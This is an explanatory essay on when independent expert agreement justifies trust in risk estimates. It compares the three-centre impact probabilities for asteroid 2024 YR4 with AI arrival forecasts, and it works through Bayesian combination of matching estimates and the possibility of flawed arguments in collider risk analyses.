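# Independent expert agreement as a reason to trust risk estimates, and whether AI arrival forecasts have it

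## What does it mean for experts to agree independently?

People who read a risk estimate can rarely check it, because they lack the data or the training. They look instead for signs that it is credible, and a common one is that other experts, working separately, reached the same answer. Laypeople deciding how seriously to take a forecast therefore need to know when they can rely on such agreement. This is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief.

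Asteroid impacts are the clearest case of agencies agreeing on a risk estimate. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.2% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032, and added that a NASA centre and the Italian service NEODyS had independently reached a consistent figure. (Later observations all but ruled the impact out.) The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025), which coordinates the tracking of such objects, listed the centres that had calculated the figure in its notice, under the heading "Impact Probability Confirmation". Given this agreement, readers who could not compute an orbit themselves had little reason to doubt the figure.

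Forecasts of advanced AI draw more criticism. Forecasting panels, research groups, AI companies and surveys of researchers all produce AI timelines, which are forecasts, usually a probability for each year, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. The dates differ by years or even decades, and critics dispute both the dates and whether publishing them is useful.

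Asteroid impacts and the arrival of AGI have little in common as risks. An asteroid follows its orbit whatever anyone thinks about it, while the arrival of AGI depends on what companies and governments choose to do. The comparison here is between the estimates, and the question is why people who cannot check either one should believe the asteroid estimate more readily.

### The argument in premises

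One answer goes like this:

1. When several reputable bodies independently reach nearly the same estimate, a person who cannot check the estimate has good reason to trust it.
2. Estimates of the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth have this kind of agreement behind them.
3. AI timelines do not.
4. So a person who cannot check either has a reason to trust the asteroid estimates that is missing for AI timelines.

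The conclusion is only that AI forecasts lack one reason for trust, and they may have others. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the rivals give, agreement from further experts, what third parties think of the rivals' competence (credentials included), signs of interest or bias, and the rivals' past record. Someone could accept all three premises and still trust a particular AI forecaster because that forecaster has been right before. To conclude that AI timelines deserve no trust at all, one would have to show that the other four kinds of evidence fail as well.

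The words "reputable" and "independently" in premise 1 are also in some tension. Goldman points out that credentials are themselves a form of agreement. Established authorities certify a newcomer when they believe the newcomer has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they consider fundamental. This is a sensible way to keep out cranks, but it also means that two reputable bodies in the same field have probably learned the same methods from similar teachers. If those methods contain a mistake, both bodies will make it.

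### What a probability estimate rests on

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 100% that a person or organisation attaches to a stated event in a stated period, given what they know at the time. Two people who know different things can therefore give different estimates without either making a mistake in arithmetic. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) described two men and an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn contains both colours, and the other knows that it contains three red balls for every black one. If they have to bet on drawing a red ball, the first must treat the chances as even, and the second will put them at 75%.

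If we add a third man to Knight's example who also knows only the colours, he too will answer 50%. The two ignorant men will then agree exactly, even though three-quarters of the balls are red. Their agreement gives a bystander no information about the balls, so it doesn't confirm their estimate.

What matters, then, is where the number comes from. Knight separated three kinds of probability, and with slight changes his division still works.

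An insurer estimates the chance that a building will burn down from how often similar buildings have burned down. Statisticians call those similar cases a reference class. Choosing one is fairly easy for buildings or drivers but much harder for political events. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the prospect, in 2015, that Greece would leave the euro. A forecaster could class that as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and there is no reason to expect the same frequency in each class.

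Some probabilities can be calculated from theory instead of counted from past events. Nobody needs to throw a perfect die thousands of times to learn that a six has one chance in six, because the answer follows from what a perfect die is. Astronomers can compute where a body will go from the laws of motion and gravitation, which they have tested for centuries, and most of the uncertainty comes from imperfect measurements of where the body is now. Estimates about asteroids use both counts and theory. ESA used a frequency when it stated that an object the size of 2024 YR4 strikes the Earth every few thousand years on average, but it calculated the 1.2% chance of 2024 YR4 itself hitting on a particular day from the asteroid's orbit.

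Knight's example of personal judgement is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. He does some calculations, but in the end he has to judge a situation so unlike any other that there are no earlier cases to consult. He still forms a view of how likely he is to be right, and he acts on it.

AI forecasts rely heavily on judgement, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls probabilities of that kind "feelings dressed up as numbers". The essay is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, for which it finds neither a usable reference class nor a theory. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are somewhat different, because some researchers have tried to derive them from theory. They assume that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain, then estimate that number. The essay considers such assumptions far more tenuous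 than anything in asteroid modelling.

Knight would have resisted a sharp line between judgement and other kinds of estimate, because he thought cases range by degrees from a group of nearly identical ones to a wholly unique decision, and that the pure extremes probably never occur. That seems right for AI as well. A forecaster who extends a trend in test scores to 2030 uses observed data, but also uses judgement in deciding that the trend will last and that the tests measure the right thing. Two such forecasters may agree on the year because the trend really does point there, or because both made the same guess about how long it will last.

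### Judging the forecaster by results

Even when nobody can inspect the reasoning behind a judgement, we can assess it by the person's track record, which is their earlier judgements scored against what happened. Knight observed that this turns a personal estimate into a statistical matter, because the forecaster's past judgements supply the cases.

A track record can show, among other things, whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% will happen. A single event shows very little. If an asteroid with an estimated 1.2% chance of hitting Earth misses, the miss fits that estimate, but it would also fit an estimate of 0.1% or 5%.

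Laypeople can use a track record to judge expertise even in a subject they do not understand. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody can assess that prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see whether it was true. A person who keeps getting such predictions right has shown laypeople some expertise, though they have to wait for the outcomes before they can judge.

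A second drawback is that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Superforecasters, a term from Tetlock's research, are people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. It is debatable how much their accuracy on elections or treaties should count when they forecast AGI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a forecaster who has called many elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record would not justify preparing for aliens. The essay argues that no track record can help with forecasts of extinction from AI, but accepts that past success is evidence of future success for milestones such as scores on particular tests. AI timelines fall somewhere between these two cases. A forecaster can build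 a record on the milestones along the way, but AGI has no agreed definition, so two people may later disagree about whether a forecast came true.

### Four things that two estimates can share

Estimates are independent if their errors do not share a cause, whether or not the estimates match. Two good thermometers in the same room will show nearly the same reading because both respond to the temperature, and they are independent as long as a fault in one does not come with a fault in the other. Goldman gives a similar condition for experts, that any connection between their opinions should come only from each opinion's connection with the truth. When several estimates are wrong because of something they have in common, the mistake is called a shared error.

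Two estimates can have four things in common: data, theory, method of calculation, and people or institutions.

One form of independence is having separate data. If two doctors look at the same scan and both see a shadow on the lung, their agreement is good evidence that the shadow is on the scan and that neither doctor was careless. But a faulty scanner or a patient who moved could still have caused the shadow. If each doctor orders a separate scan on a different machine and both scans show the shadow, those explanations are largely ruled out.

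A theory is an assumption about how something works. Suppose two cooks weigh the same joint of meat on their own scales, then apply the same theory, that meat needs a fixed number of minutes per kilogram. They have separate data and will get nearly the same cooking time. If the theory doesn't suit a joint of that shape, both times will leave the meat raw in the middle. A cook who used a meat thermometer instead would have found that it was undercooked.

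A method of calculation is the procedure that turns data and theory into a number. If two accountants add up the same receipts under the same tax rules, using a spreadsheet with a wrong formula, their totals will agree to the penny. If one of them works by hand instead, the totals will differ and someone will look for the reason. Shared data is an advantage here, because the receipts cannot explain the difference, so the error must be in the calculation.

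People and institutions can be less independent of each other than they look. A driver who doubts a mechanic's diagnosis may gain little from asking a second mechanic who trained under the first, has read the first one's report, or is paid by the same owner if the repair goes ahead. A mechanic across town with no stake in the repair is a better check, though he may still have learned the same theory about what a given noise means.

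Social scientists have long drawn a similar distinction, which they call triangulation. In *Triangulation*, Denzin (2015) names four types, which use several data sources, observers, theories, or research methods such as interviews and surveys. Denzin does not think researchers should expect the results to converge, and he values triangulation for adding depth to an interpretation rather than as a test of truth. He argues that the meanings of social life keep changing, both for the people in it and for those who study them. This argument has little force for an asteroid, which will either hit the Earth on a given day or miss it, but it has more for AGI, because people can dispute what the term means as well as when AGI will arrive.

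Experts can talk to each other and still be independent. The philosopher Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two meanings of independence between experts. One is that each expert decides for herself. In his example, Jill explains her reasoning to Iris, and Iris still decides for herself because she tests it against what she knows before accepting the conclusion. If Iris had accepted the conclusion simply because Jill held it, she would not have used her own knowledge, and nobody would have heard any objection that only she could have raised.

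The other meaning is that experts approach the problem from different perspectives. Wright remarks that ten identical experts would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. On a question about long-term unemployment, he contrasts three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve with a group of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist. The three from the Federal Reserve might each think entirely for themselves and still overlook the same thing.

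This helps with a worry that would otherwise defeat premise 1. In *The Epistemology of Agreement and the Independence Thesis*, Lougheed asks whether scientists who accept evolution or climate change reached those views independently of their colleagues, and suspects that many did not. If only isolated experts counted, widespread scientific agreement would lose much of its force. But the premise doesn't require isolation. A scientist's agreement adds support if they read a colleague's work, tried to find a flaw in it, and would have rejected the result on finding one, but not if they merely repeat the result.

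The case of asteroid 2024 YR4 also shows that "independent" in premise 2 can be read in more than one way. *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025), a document on NASA's report server, says that the three asteroid centres "independently estimated" the danger. Scientific American describes the same work as independent number crunching at three facilities, all of it on the same observations. Like the two doctors with one scan, the centres can catch one another's calculation errors, but an error in the observations would affect all three.

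## How do three asteroid centres arrive at the same impact probability?

On 11 March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to the Earth in 2028. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center (MPC), which collects measurements of asteroid positions for the International Astronomical Union. He told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question", and the story made headlines around the world the next day.

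Nobody had checked Marsden's result, and nobody outside the Minor Planet Center could have checked it properly. In *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, the planetary scientist Chapman (1998) explains that Marsden held new observations for a month and analysed them himself before releasing them. Within hours of the announcement, colleagues persuaded him to release the latest ones. A few hours later, Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans in Pasadena and Karri Muinonen in Helsinki had calculated that the chance of an impact was essentially zero. Two astronomers asked Marsden for a public correction that evening, but he refused. He withdrew the warning late the next day, after astronomers found images from 1990 that pinned down the orbit. Chapman regards those images as a bonus, because every other orbit expert had already ruled out an impact without them.

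Marsden (1999) gives a different account in *1997 XF11*. He thought the asteroid deserved attention that nobody was giving it, and he credits the quick discovery of the 1990 images to the MPC, which had published where the asteroid should have been that year. He concedes that he overstated one claim when he called it "virtually certain" that the asteroid would come closer than the Moon. Muinonen later put the chance at 72%. Marsden also accepts that a collision in 2028 would have required something highly unusual, such as an earlier encounter with another asteroid. But the 2028 pass would have changed the asteroid's orbit, and some of the possible new orbits led to an impact in 2037 or 2040. He estimated the chance of such an impact at just under 1 in 100,000 at most, before the 1990 images ruled it out.

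The two men disagree about whether the announcement did any good, but both accept that the observations available in March 1998 gave no ordinary reason to expect an impact in 2028. Marsden had the official position and all the data but still left the public with the wrong impression. Other people only had to do the calculation with the same data to correct it. Chapman adds that the observations Marsden had released by late December 1997 were already enough to rule out an impact, but nobody had used them to do the calculation.

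Chapman wanted the MPC to release observations as fast as possible, and he wanted other groups to check any alarming result before publication. Such checks soon became possible. Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues (2024), in *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System*, trace automated monitoring back to the 1997 XF11 affair. The University of Pisa started NEODyS in 1999. Shortly afterwards, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the Sentry system, which its Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) now runs. ESA founded its Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre (NEOCC) in 2013. The NEOCC relied on NEODyS for impact probabilities until 2020, when it began calculating them with its own software, now named Aegis.

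### From observations to a probability

An observation is a position in the sky at a stated time. Observatories around the world send their observations to the MPC, which publishes them. Each observation is slightly wrong, perhaps because the image is blurred, the telescope's clock is slow, or the star catalogue used for reference contains errors.

The software then looks for the orbit that best fits the observations. It starts from a rough orbit, predicts where the asteroid should have appeared at the time of each observation, and compares the predictions with the measurements. It adjusts the orbit and repeats this until it can't reduce the differences further. Aegis's predictions account for the gravity of the Sun, the planets, the Moon, Pluto and 16 large asteroids, with small corrections for relativity.

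Aegis gives more weight to more precise observations. It divides each difference between an observed and a predicted position by the expected error of that measurement, squares the result, and finds the orbit that minimises the total. A measurement with an expected error of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) therefore counts 100 times as much as one with an expected error of 1 arcsecond. Aegis also discards measurements that lie too far from the fit. People have to decide how much error to expect from each telescope and when to reject a measurement, and two centres can make different choices.

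Aegis adjusts for observations that are not independent. Measurements from the same telescope on the same night may share an error, for instance from a slow clock. When a telescope supplies more than four measurements within eight hours, Aegis multiplies the expected error of each by √(N/4), where N is the number of measurements, so twenty measurements carry as much weight as four.

Many slightly different orbits fit the observations nearly as well as the best one, and together they make up the region of uncertainty. This region is usually much longer in one direction than in the others. Aegis samples many orbits along that direction, out to five standard deviations on either side of the best fit, and calculates where each would take the asteroid over the next 100 years.

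An imaginary flat sheet through the centre of the Earth, facing the oncoming asteroid, shows which sample orbits hit. Each orbit that comes near the Earth makes a dot on the sheet, and the dots form a long streak. Dots inside a disc centred on the Earth are impacts. The disc is wider than the Earth because gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. Its radius is the Earth's radius multiplied by √(1 + v²/u²), where v is the Earth's escape velocity, 11.2 km per second, and u is the asteroid's speed relative to the Earth before the Earth's gravity accelerates it. For 2024 YR4, u was about 13 km per second, so the disc was about 1.3 times as wide as the Earth, or about 17,000 km across.

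The impact probability is the share of the region that falls on this target, with orbits close to the best fit counting for more. When the streak runs across the Earth, Aegis cuts the part inside the disc into thin slices and adds them up:

IP = (1/√2π) Σ e^(−σ²/2) Δσ

Here σ is a slice's distance, in standard deviations, from the best fit, and Δσ is the slice's width. The sum is the area under the part of a bell curve that lies over the Earth.

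Another way to estimate the impact probability is the Monte Carlo method, which draws orbits at random from the region and counts how many hit Earth. It needs fewer assumptions, but finding a one-in-a-million impact takes about a million orbits. That is too slow for dozens of asteroids a day, so ESA keeps it for difficult cases.

### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose the Earth is a target 17,000 km wide. The observations show only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1,700,000 km long that includes the Earth, and every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth takes up 1% of the line, so the impact probability is 1%.

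New observations now rule out 60% of the line, leaving 680,000 km. If the Earth is in the part that is left, it takes up 2.5% of it, and the probability has risen to 2.5%. If the Earth is in the part that the observations ruled out, the probability is zero. Here is what would happen to 100 asteroids that all started in this position:

| Length of line still possible | Impact probability if it includes the Earth | Asteroids out of 100 that get this far |
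|---|---|---|
| 1,700,000 km | 1% | 100 |
| 680,000 km | 2.5% | 40 |
| 340,000 km | 5% | 20 |
| 85,000 km | 20% | 5 |
| 17,000 km | 100% | 1 |

Of the 20 asteroids that reach 5%, 19 miss. A rising estimate doesn't mean that the danger is growing or that the first estimate was too low, though people who watch it climb may conclude either. The original 1% already allowed for a 40% chance of rising to 2.5% and a 60% chance of falling to zero, which average out to 1%.

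In reality, some points are more likely than others and the region shrinks a little with each night's observations, so the probability may take several days to fall. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern.

### The estimates for 2024 YR4

An ATLAS survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth. All three centres soon estimated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit on 22 December 2032. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) reports that their first figures were within 20% of one another. That difference still led to two official ratings on the Torino Scale, which grades impact hazards for the public from 0 to 10. ESA and NEODyS, whose figures were slightly higher, put the asteroid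 at level 1, while CNEOS had it at level 0 until more observations arrived.

In January, wildfires in California closed JPL, and its servers shut down for the first time in decades. CNEOS staff kept working from other states, and the two centres in Italy carried on. Having more than one centre helps keep the work going during such a shutdown, and would do so even if they all used identical software.

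The centres disagreed more around 21 January, when CNEOS put the probability at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. At 1% the International Asteroid Warning Network has to notify the United Nations, so the centres might soon have disagreed in public about whether the asteroid warranted an international warning.

*Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides by one of the CNEOS scientists who did the calculations, lists the meetings that followed. NASA's planetary defence office met the NEOCC on 21 January, and technical staff from all three centres met on 22 and 23 January. They compared their results and looked at possible sources of difference: the weights each centre gave the data, the observations it rejected, and how it treated timing errors. They decided that minor differences were acceptable, but that all three estimates should cross 1% at the same time. Borzych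 adds that they agreed to verify one another's data without changing their own methods.

All three centres' estimates crossed 1% on 27 January, and two days later the network issued its first warning outside an exercise. The estimates rose partly because of the meetings and partly because the Very Large Telescope in Chile had supplied very accurate observations on 21 January.

The centres expected the probability to change. On 4 February Farnocchia showed the network simulations of how further observations might affect it. It was likely to fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would rise above 20%. It peaked on 18 February, when CNEOS gave 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. New observations halved ESA's figure the next day. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, gave 0.004% as all three centres' result, and on 8 March they formally excluded an impact with the Earth in 2032.

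That left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. Readers can check this with a table of the bell curve and the figures in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026). Before the new observations, the best estimate was that the asteroid would cross a line through the Earth at a point 269,000 km from the planet, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if it crossed between 257,870 and 260,500 km on the same side. That band lies 0.37 to 0.48 standard deviations from the best estimate and contains about 4% of the bell curve's area.

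The James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. The new best estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. The Moon was now almost 28 standard deviations away, where the probability under the bell curve is negligible. According to IAWN's status page *2024 YR4*, NASA and ESA both put the probability of a lunar impact at zero.

Webb's observations also tested the earlier work, placing the asteroid half a standard deviation from the position predicted from the 2025 orbit. If the observations all three centres used in 2025 had been badly wrong, the asteroid would probably have been farther from that position. The centres' agreement could not have revealed such an error, because they all used the same observations.

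### How separate the centres are

The centres share almost all of their data. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations of the asteroid. All of them were reported to the Minor Planet Center (MPC), and each centre takes them from there.

The observations, however, came from 63 different stations, each with its own equipment, so a slow clock at one station would show up as a disagreement with the others. Micheli and colleagues describe how observers preserved this check when the asteroid became so faint that only the largest telescopes could see it. The warning network helped them avoid duplicating one another's work, but kept enough overlap that no result depended on a single station. Astronomers also remeasured some of the earliest images, because observations made while the asteroid was close to the Earth strongly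 affected the calculated orbit. Much of the independence in an asteroid estimate therefore comes from the observers, and the number of centres doesn't reflect it.

The centres also share some of their theory. Aegis takes the planets' positions from JPL's tables, makes basically the same assumptions as CNEOS about each telescope's typical error, and corrects for errors in star catalogues using Farnocchia and colleagues' method. If those assumptions about errors were too optimistic, NASA and ESA would both calculate too small a region of uncertainty.

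The law of gravitation is a much smaller worry, but other forces also act on a small asteroid. Sunlight and the heat the asteroid gives off both push it slightly. For two very small objects, 2006 RH120 and 2010 RF12, CNEOS includes a sideways force that Aegis cannot yet model. CNEOS's Sentry system found a chance of more than 1 in 1,000 that each would hit the Earth, while Aegis found no possible impacts.

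ESA's Aegis software was also developed from the NEODyS programs, by SpaceDyS, a company founded out of the Pisa research group behind NEODyS. Before ESA put Aegis into service, staff spent about two years comparing its results with those of the older software, and they began operations only when the two agreed satisfactorily. This was a sensible test, but it would not have revealed any mistake that Aegis had inherited from the older software. A match between ESA and NEODyS is therefore weaker evidence than a match between either of them and NASA.

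Sentry at first used methods similar to those of NEODyS. CNEOS scientists published a new method in 2021, and Sentry no longer depends on sampling orbits along a single line. The Japanese space agency calculated the risk from 2024 YR4 with software that it also uses to track space probes, and its results were similar throughout, though slightly lower. The software also took its observations from the MPC, but it probably has less in common with the Pisa programs than Aegis does.

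### How closely they agree on other asteroids

2024 YR4 had hundreds of observations, and every centre followed it closely. Fenucci and colleagues examined how well the systems agree in general by comparing Aegis with Sentry across ESA's and NASA's published lists of possible impactors. They took each asteroid's most likely impact in one system and looked for an impact within 20 days of it in the other.

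The two probabilities were within a factor of ten of each other in about 85% of cases. They were within a factor of about three in 55 to 78% of cases, depending on which probabilities were included and which system supplied the starting point. Agreement within a factor of three was least common for impacts with a probability above 1 in 1,000, which mattered most, although there were few of these. Sentry's figures tended to be higher, and the paper does not identify the cause.

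Fenucci and colleagues call this good agreement, and for most practical purposes it is. The largest differences concern impacts decades away or objects smaller than about 20 metres. But the centres' estimates often differ much more than they did for 2024 YR4, so people who know impact monitoring only from that asteroid would expect closer agreement than there is.

On 16 March 2023 the centres had 31 observations of the asteroid 2023 DZ2 and calculated its chance of hitting Earth in 2027. Aegis gave about 1 in 139,000, NEODyS 1 in 62,500 and Sentry 1 in 7,700, so the highest figure was 18 times the lowest. ESA's staff tried to attribute the gap between Aegis and NEODyS, which use similar methods, to the different coordinates in which the two programs describe an orbit. But when they ran Aegis with NEODyS's coordinates, the result was still only about half of NEODyS's. Drawing 300,000 orbits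 at random gave about 1 in 20,000.

The next day the MPC published 25 more observations, and all three systems gave about 1 in 1,000. By 21 March all of them had removed the asteroid from their lists. None of the centres had needed to change its method. The result had depended heavily on choices inside the software when there were few observations, but hardly at all once there were more. Agreement between different methods is therefore useful evidence that the number comes mainly from the observations.

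### Does joint checking weaken the agreement?

The three centres compare their impact probabilities every day through a private mailing list. In serious cases, when a possible impact scores above −2 on the Palermo Scale, all three verify the result, investigate any significant differences, and coordinate its publication once the checks have succeeded. The scale compares the risk from one possible impact with the background risk, over the same period, from all asteroids of that size or larger. It is logarithmic, so a score of −2 means one hundredth of the background risk. This procedure is close to what Chapman asked for in 1998, and it would have stopped Marsden's announcement.

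The centres apply the rule with some discretion. On the first day of 2023 DZ2, Sentry's score was −2.07, just below the threshold, so all three published their very different numbers. By the next day the score was about −1.1, above the threshold, but the results already agreed, and the centres posted them without a special check. ESA, JPL and the MPC also decided to hold back a result for the object 2024 BY15 until they knew more about what it was, because its orbit is much like the Earth's and the forces on it match those expected for an artificial satellite.

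An obvious objection is that if the centres talk before they publish, the public sees only figures that have been through a process meant to bring them together. A reader who finds three matching numbers cannot tell whether they matched from the start. The plan to cross 1% together makes this worse, because it set a target for the results themselves. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by scientists at the three centres, describes their work on faulty observations as "ensuring convergence among independent analyses". A sceptic could reply that analyses are not very independent if the scientists doing them make sure that they converge.

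How serious this is depends on what the centres exchange. If one centre raises its estimate because the other two are higher, its agreement adds nothing, just as Wright's Iris would have added nothing by accepting Jill's conclusion because Jill held it. But if a colleague points out that a telescope relied on an outdated star catalogue, and the centre stops using that telescope's measurements, it has removed an error. It would have had the same reason to do so even if the correction had moved its estimate further from the others.

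The evidence from 2024 YR4 fits the second description better. The meetings were about how far to trust particular observations, and each centre kept its own method. If the centres had been copying one another, they would have had no reason to publish different peaks of 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The fact that they crossed the 1% threshold together is harder to defend as evidence, but it probably did little harm to accuracy. The threshold mainly determines who is notified, and an asteroid with a 1.1% chance of impact is hardly more dangerous than one with a 0.9% chance.

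Joint checking also carries a risk. When three groups discuss which observations to reject, they may all adopt the same wrong answer, when one of them might have got it right alone. Their agreement would then hide the mistake. New observations are likely to expose it within days or weeks, as long as the asteroid remains visible. Reconciling results would be much more dangerous in a field where years pass before anyone can test an estimate.

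Three matching figures give someone who cannot compute an orbit good evidence that nobody has repeated the mistake of 1998, when one person misjudged data that others would have read correctly. The number of separate observing stations and the results of later observations are better guides to whether the data are sound. How much a second or third matching figure should raise confidence is partly a matter of arithmetic and depends on how likely the centres are to be wrong together.

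The centres could make their agreement easier to judge by also publishing the figures each had before the discussions began. Borzych did this for 2024 YR4 about four months later, in a review that gives 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%. Those figures are better evidence of what separate calculations produce than the fact that all three centres passed 1% on the same day.

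## How much should a second matching estimate change one's mind?

Suppose one expert puts the chance of some disaster at 10%, and a second gives the same figure. If the second expert found separate evidence of danger, a listener should think the chance is well above 10%. If the second expert only repeated the first one's calculation, the listener should still think the chance is 10%, but has less reason to fear that the figure is a mistake. These two effects are easy to confuse because the listener hears the same number either way.

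### When the second expert has new evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1:99, and 10% means odds of 1:9. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that evidence if the disaster is coming, divided by the probability of finding it if the disaster is not coming.

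Suppose both experts would say 1% before looking at any evidence. The first studies some evidence and moves to 10%. This raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11. The second expert studies different evidence and also moves to 10%. A listener who trusts them both should multiply the original odds by 11 twice, which gives 121:99, or about 55%.

Two experts who both say 10% can justify a belief of 55%, because neither knew what the other had found. Each would move to 55% on learning it.

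If both experts studied the same evidence, the listener should count it once and stay at 10%. If the evidence partly overlaps, the right estimate is in between. Suppose each expert has two pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, and they share one of them. Together they have three different pieces, which multiply the odds by about 36 and raise the probability to 27%.

The listener also needs to know where the experts started. If they began at 30% and separate evidence brought each of them down to 10%, the combined evidence should bring the listener down further still. The same two figures of 10% can therefore support very different conclusions:

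| How the two experts reached 10% | What the listener should believe |
|---|---|
| Up from 1%, on separate evidence | 55% |
| Up from 1%, with half of each expert's evidence in common | 27% |
| Up from 1%, on the same evidence | 10% |
| Started at 10% and found nothing to change it | 10% |
| Down from 30%, on separate evidence | 3% |

The asteroid centres use the same observations, so if two of them put the chance of an impact at 1.2%, the figure ESA once gave for 2024 YR4, we should still believe 1.2%. Treating their figures as separate evidence would give absurd results. Suppose we start with a one-in-a-million chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth on a particular day. Moving to 1.2% after the first centre's estimate multiplies the odds by about 12,000. If we multiplied them by the same amount again for the second centre, we would conclude that an impact was more than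 99% likely.

### When the second expert checks the first

If a type of calculation is wrong one time in 100 and two people do it with independent errors, both will be wrong one time in 10,000. Even then, their wrong answers will usually differ, so matching answers are even less likely to be wrong.

Now suppose that half of all errors are shared, perhaps because both people use the same faulty table. Each calculation is still wrong one time in 100, but both are wrong together about one time in 200, and their answers may well match. The second calculation only halves the risk of a mistake, whereas it would cut that risk a hundredfold if the errors were independent. A third or a tenth person using the same table would hardly reduce the risk further.

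This can happen even when the task is as simple as counting. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but they have 46. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this as an example of how long a scientific mistake can last. The paper is mainly about how the possibility of a mistake should change an estimate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

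They start from the fact that a report can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the probability that readers actually want is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the report's estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of the catastrophe if it is. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

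One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, some people worried that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the stars have survived. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

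Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion survived the flaw. This shows how hard it is to choose a value for P(X|¬A), and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be. Their formula is a good reason not to take "two in a billion" at face value, but it doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

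A similar problem arose with the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that he and his colleagues had made a mistake was far greater than that, however careful they were.

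Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw in a report might just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. They also admit that their argument could be wrong, but even a 10% chance that it is right would raise the overall estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### What a second calculation can and cannot catch

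Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. A model applies a general theory to a particular case, for example by specifying which planets' gravity to include when calculating an asteroid's path. Repeating the calculation catches only calculation errors. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. A second team using the same model would have made the same wrong prediction.

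A second argument that relies on different theories gives more protection. Mangano and Steven Giddings made three arguments about black holes at the LHC:

1. Several physical theories imply that such small black holes would evaporate at once.
2. Any that lasted would be a danger only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they could not.
3. If they lasted and did lose their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it has left to exist, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

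If physicists are wrong about evaporation, the other two arguments still stand. Ord and colleagues thought that having all three made the case much stronger, but still wanted further analysis before anyone relied on it.

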